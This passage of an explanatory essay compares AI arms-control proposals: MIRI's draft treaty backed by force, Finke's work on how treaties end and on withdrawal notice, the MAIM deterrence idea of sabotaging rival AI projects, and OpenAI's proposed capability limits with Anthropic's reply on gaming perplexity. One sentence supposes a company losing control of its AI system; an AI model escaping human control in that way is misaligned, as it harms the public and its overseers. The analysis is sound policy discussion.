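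The cited precedents are the Stuxnet computer program, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states will use force to stop a weapons programme, but they are mixed evidence that force works. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq went on to build secret plants that inspectors missed. Iran may now leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Unlike China, Russia and North Korea, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

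Yudkowsky wants the threat spelled out because, he argues, wars often begin when one side fails to see that the other will fight. He mentions the view that Hitler misread polite British warnings about Poland in 1939. A clear threat reduces that risk, provided governments also agree on what would trigger it.

### The missing political will

MIRI acknowledges in its opening summary that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. It also acknowledges that the United States would lose its lead in AI. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until the last stage, whereas MIRI's would freeze the main source of the American lead at the start. That should make it easier for China to accept and harder for the United States.

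MIRI's *Summary* of the draft replies that many policies lack political support until they suddenly gain it. A crisis or near miss might change governments' minds. Until then, the United States and China could start with smaller steps, such as a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and then tell each other about large training runs in advance.

The 1963 test ban supports drafting AI treaties in advance, since the Cuban missile crisis made leaders more willing to accept terms that already existed. Having a draft ready could save months in a similar crisis over AI. But many drafts are never followed by a crisis that could lead to their adoption, and a near miss with AI would help only if people survived it and understood what had happened.

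### How should an AI treaty end?

The limits in MIRI's draft have no end date. They would stay until the United States and China agreed to relax them, which MIRI thinks could take decades. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that governments will want to know how a treaty ends before they sign it.

Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have agreed to a ceiling on training compute, and that they can't switch off each other's chips. They would comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputations. Finke then looks at how earlier treaties end, using examples that include START, the ABM Treaty, the Washington Naval Treaty and the Paris climate agreement. None states what would have to be true for its members to consider the job finished. They mostly set a fixed term or state how an unhappy member can leave.

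Most supporters of an AI treaty want to resume development once it is safe, so the treaty needs conditions for raising its limits. Finke wants these conditions to track the real danger, be easy to check, respect national sovereignty and have some precedent. Simple conditions tend to track the danger poorly. A fixed date is easy to check but has no connection with safety. A period without AI accidents would be poor evidence about stronger systems, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident on purpose.

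Finke recommends a treaty that would limit AI from the first day but leave the conditions for relaxing those limits to be decided later. The treaty would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states agreed to study the ozone layer before they agreed on any cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals. AI develops too fast to follow that order, so Finke's treaty would start with the limits. If members could not agree on conditions within five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it.

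The two proposals differ most in what happens when governments disagree. An extension under Finke's plan needs agreement, so a government that wanted to race could refuse one. Under MIRI's draft, the more cautious of the two leading powers could keep the limits in place against the other's wishes. New START shows the risk of a fixed term, since it expired without a successor. But an unlimited term does not stop a country from leaving, as the United States did in 2002 when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty, which had no end date.

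Finke would let members leave on four months' notice, because that is about how long the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken. If an outsider began to catch up, members could then respond in time. That is short even by the standards of other treaties: in a study of 86 agreements, nearly three-quarters had longer notice periods. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would prefer no right to withdraw at all, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty, which nobody could leave for about fourteen years. (The paper also gives that period as 24 years, and wrongly puts the NPT's notice period at six months instead of three.)

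Finke also warns that developers who expect a treaty to end will use its last months to prepare, as Britain and Japan did with their battleships. Finke favours a ceiling that rises in small steps, which would give them less to prepare for.

### Deterrence instead of a ban

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, drew a different lesson from the Cold War. They argued that a treaty without a threat of force behind it would be ineffective, because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They expected states to restrain each other by threatening sabotage.

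Hendrycks and his co-authors named mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would first spy on the project, then sabotage it secretly, and finally attack its data centres or power plants. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors thought the major powers were already in this position. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating what they would attack and by building data centres away from cities.

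MAIM has an advantage over a ban because governments don't have to trust each other or sign anything. But the comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could destroy the other's weapons before they were used. MAIM requires each side to be able to disable the other's project, so each has a reason to hide or protect its own, and the threat weakens if either succeeds. MAIM is closer to the preventive attack on the Soviet bomb programme that some Americans favoured in the 1940s, which would have had little chance of success, partly because nobody knew where the targets were.

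MAIM also has a timing problem. A nuclear power can wait to retaliate until it has been attacked, and an attack is hard to mistake. Under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, and nobody knows how to recognise the last safe moment to do so. If a government had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to succeed, there would be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one such mistake within ten years. Each mistake could lead to an attack on a nuclear power. Waiting for better evidence would reduce these mistakes but might mean acting too late.

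MAIM also deals mainly with bids for dominance. A company trying only to make a better product might lose control of its system without its rivals seeing a reason to attack.

MIRI's draft relies on the same threat, so the two lessons conflict less than they seem to. The main difference is that under a treaty, governments would agree in advance on what is forbidden, and inspectors could show that a suspicion was wrong. A government that believed in MAIM would have good reason to want both.

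### Limits that companies set

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

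Finke had suggested something like this in July. A limit on what AI can do would follow the danger more closely than a limit on compute, and would not go out of date as training became more efficient. But it is hard to find a measure that companies can't cheat.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by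 rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. That can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

Kaplan's last objection also applied to earlier arms control. When the naval powers limited battleships, they built large cruisers, and when the superpowers limited missile launchers, they put more warheads on each missile. Those limits still did some good, and several measures used together would be harder to get around than one. But an AI company could change its training methods within months, whereas a navy needed years to design a new class of cruiser.

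OpenAI's proposal is closer in content to the rules biologists set at the 1975 Asilomar conference than to a treaty. Both let the work continue with safeguards matched to the estimated danger, and the biologists, like the AI companies, were setting rules for themselves. But AI companies, unlike the biologists, could gain a great deal by cheating in secret. In that respect they are more like the naval powers, and each will keep to a limit only while it believes its rivals are doing so.

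A pledge among companies has to solve the same problems as a treaty but lacks a treaty's powers. No company can demand to inspect a rival's unreleased models or impose sanctions on a Chinese laboratory. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products might also break competition law unless governments approved it. Governments could supply the missing powers, as the National Institutes of Health did for biologists in 1976. They could make an agreed limit compulsory at home and then negotiate it with each other, and the companies would already have done some of the work of choosing a measure.
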